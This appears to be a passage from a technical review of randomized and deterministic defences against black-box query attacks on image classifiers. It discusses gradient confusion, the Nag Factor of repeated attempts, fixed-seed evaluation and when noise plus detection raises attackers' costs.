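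### A fixed bias in the scores

Averaging removes random errors but leaves a fixed bias in place. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use this in a defence that makes no random draws. For each query, it looks for altered probabilities whose margin f̃ has a gradient pointing away from the true one:

$$\min\; \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x)\big\rangle$$

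The defence limits the total change to the probabilities and keeps the top label the same. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, it reduced the Square attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 47.3% under random scaling by 0.5 to 10. It reduced SignHunter's success rate from 99.0% to 14.5%, compared with 21.1% under the same random scaling.

The reason the defence works is less clear. In theory, it works better if the gradient opposes the true one, at an angle above 90 degrees. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was only 25 to 28 degrees, and a small step 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a step in the right direction. Successful Square attacks took an average of 11 queries with the defence and 112 without it, so attacks seem either to succeed almost immediately or to get stuck.

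An attacker who learns a defence's pattern may be able to get around it. An earlier deterministic defence, AAA, reshapes the reported margin into a wave so that attacks get stuck in its dips. Dashtbani and colleagues got past it by making the attack reverse direction after several failed steps. This raised the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks needed about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115.

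Javeri and colleagues tested their own defence on ImageNet against the same reversal, which succeeded on 30.1% of images, and against averaging ten queries, which succeeded on 24.0%. The better of the two attacks succeeded on 36.2% of images against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. Neither attack was designed for gradient confusion, so one that was might do better. Their defence also adds about 15% to running time and, like random scaling, does nothing against attackers who use only labels.

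### One success in many attempts

Randomness can also help an attacker who simply submits the same image again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

| Success per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
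| One in three | 70.4% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |

In the three-model example, a change that fools only one model has a one-in-three chance of fooling a model picked at random. An attacker who tries it ten times is almost certain to succeed at least once, whereas a majority vote over the same models would stop all ten attempts.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares a randomized classifier with a copy that uses the same random draw every time. On average the two are equally accurate on the first attempt, but only the randomized one gives the attacker new chances after that. The paper calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

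One experiment tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping the results into separate votes. Accuracy under repeated requests was lower than that of the fixed version at every vote size tested, including the usual 100 copies. The images had not been adversarially altered, so the experiment measures how often ordinary errors appear when someone repeats a request.

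Voting over more copies makes such errors rarer. Suppose 60% of an image's noisy copies get the right label and the rest share one wrong label. A single copy is wrong 40% of the time, and a vote over 100 copies is wrong about 1.7% of the time. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 82% chance of getting at least one wrong vote.

A defender could compute the random draw from the image itself, so that repeating a query always gives the same answer. But the attacker could get a new draw by changing one pixel value by one level.

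### Testing with the randomness removed

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a deterministic version alongside any randomized defence. They did this for three defences by fixing the random seed and running PGD on both versions of each.

Randomized smoothing was about equally robust with fixed and random noise once the vote used five or more noisy copies, so the protection came from combining predictions. A defence that refines noisy images with an energy-based model, which scores how typical an image looks, also performed almost identically with fixed noise.

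DiffPure, by contrast, kept 88% accuracy under attack when its noise was random and 67% when it was fixed. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three were enough to match the accuracy with random noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising.

Their attack was too weak to support that conclusion. The 88% is close to DiffPure's clean accuracy, while stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to below 50%. An attacker can also easily average over two known patterns, so accuracy may have jumped from 67% to 83% only because PGD was following gradients for the wrong pattern. When Liu and colleagues revealed all the noise to a stronger attacker, little more than a third of the robustness remained.

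Removing the randomness is still a useful test. If the fixed version is equally robust, the defender can drop the random draws. If it is much weaker, the draws may have different weaknesses, or the randomness may have been hiding gradients from the attack. An evaluator has to attack many draws together to find out which.

A fixed defence also allows a brute-force check. Lucas and colleagues take slices of one to six dimensions through the space around an image and test a grid of points in each. They then check whether PGD finds an adversarial example in every slice where the grid does. They tried this on discontinuous activation, a defence that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already broken in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Of the images that at least one search method showed to be vulnerable, the grid found 95% and a single run of PGD found 63%. For an undefended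 network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap for the defended network is a sign of gradient masking.

### When extra queries are a real obstacle

Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against query attacks. How much it helps depends on what a failed attempt costs the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the defender detects and blocks the attacker after a failure with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being blocked is

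$$\frac{q}{1-(1-q)(1-d)}$$

If q is one in three, this is 33% when the defender catches every failure, 50% when the defender catches half and 83% when the defender catches one in ten. Noise and detection work well together because averaging out the noise requires many queries on nearly identical images. However, Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, so the defender has to store and compare a long history of queries.

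Noise is therefore worth adding to a service that charges for queries, limits them or monitors them for repetition, especially if the model has already been adversarially trained. It helps little where attackers can make unlimited free attempts and need only one success, as with a malware scanner they can run on their own computers.

Noise also offers little protection against an attacker who makes an adversarial example on a substitute model and submits it once. If the example fools the original model, random scaling and gradient confusion will not stop it. Qin and colleagues did not test such attacks.
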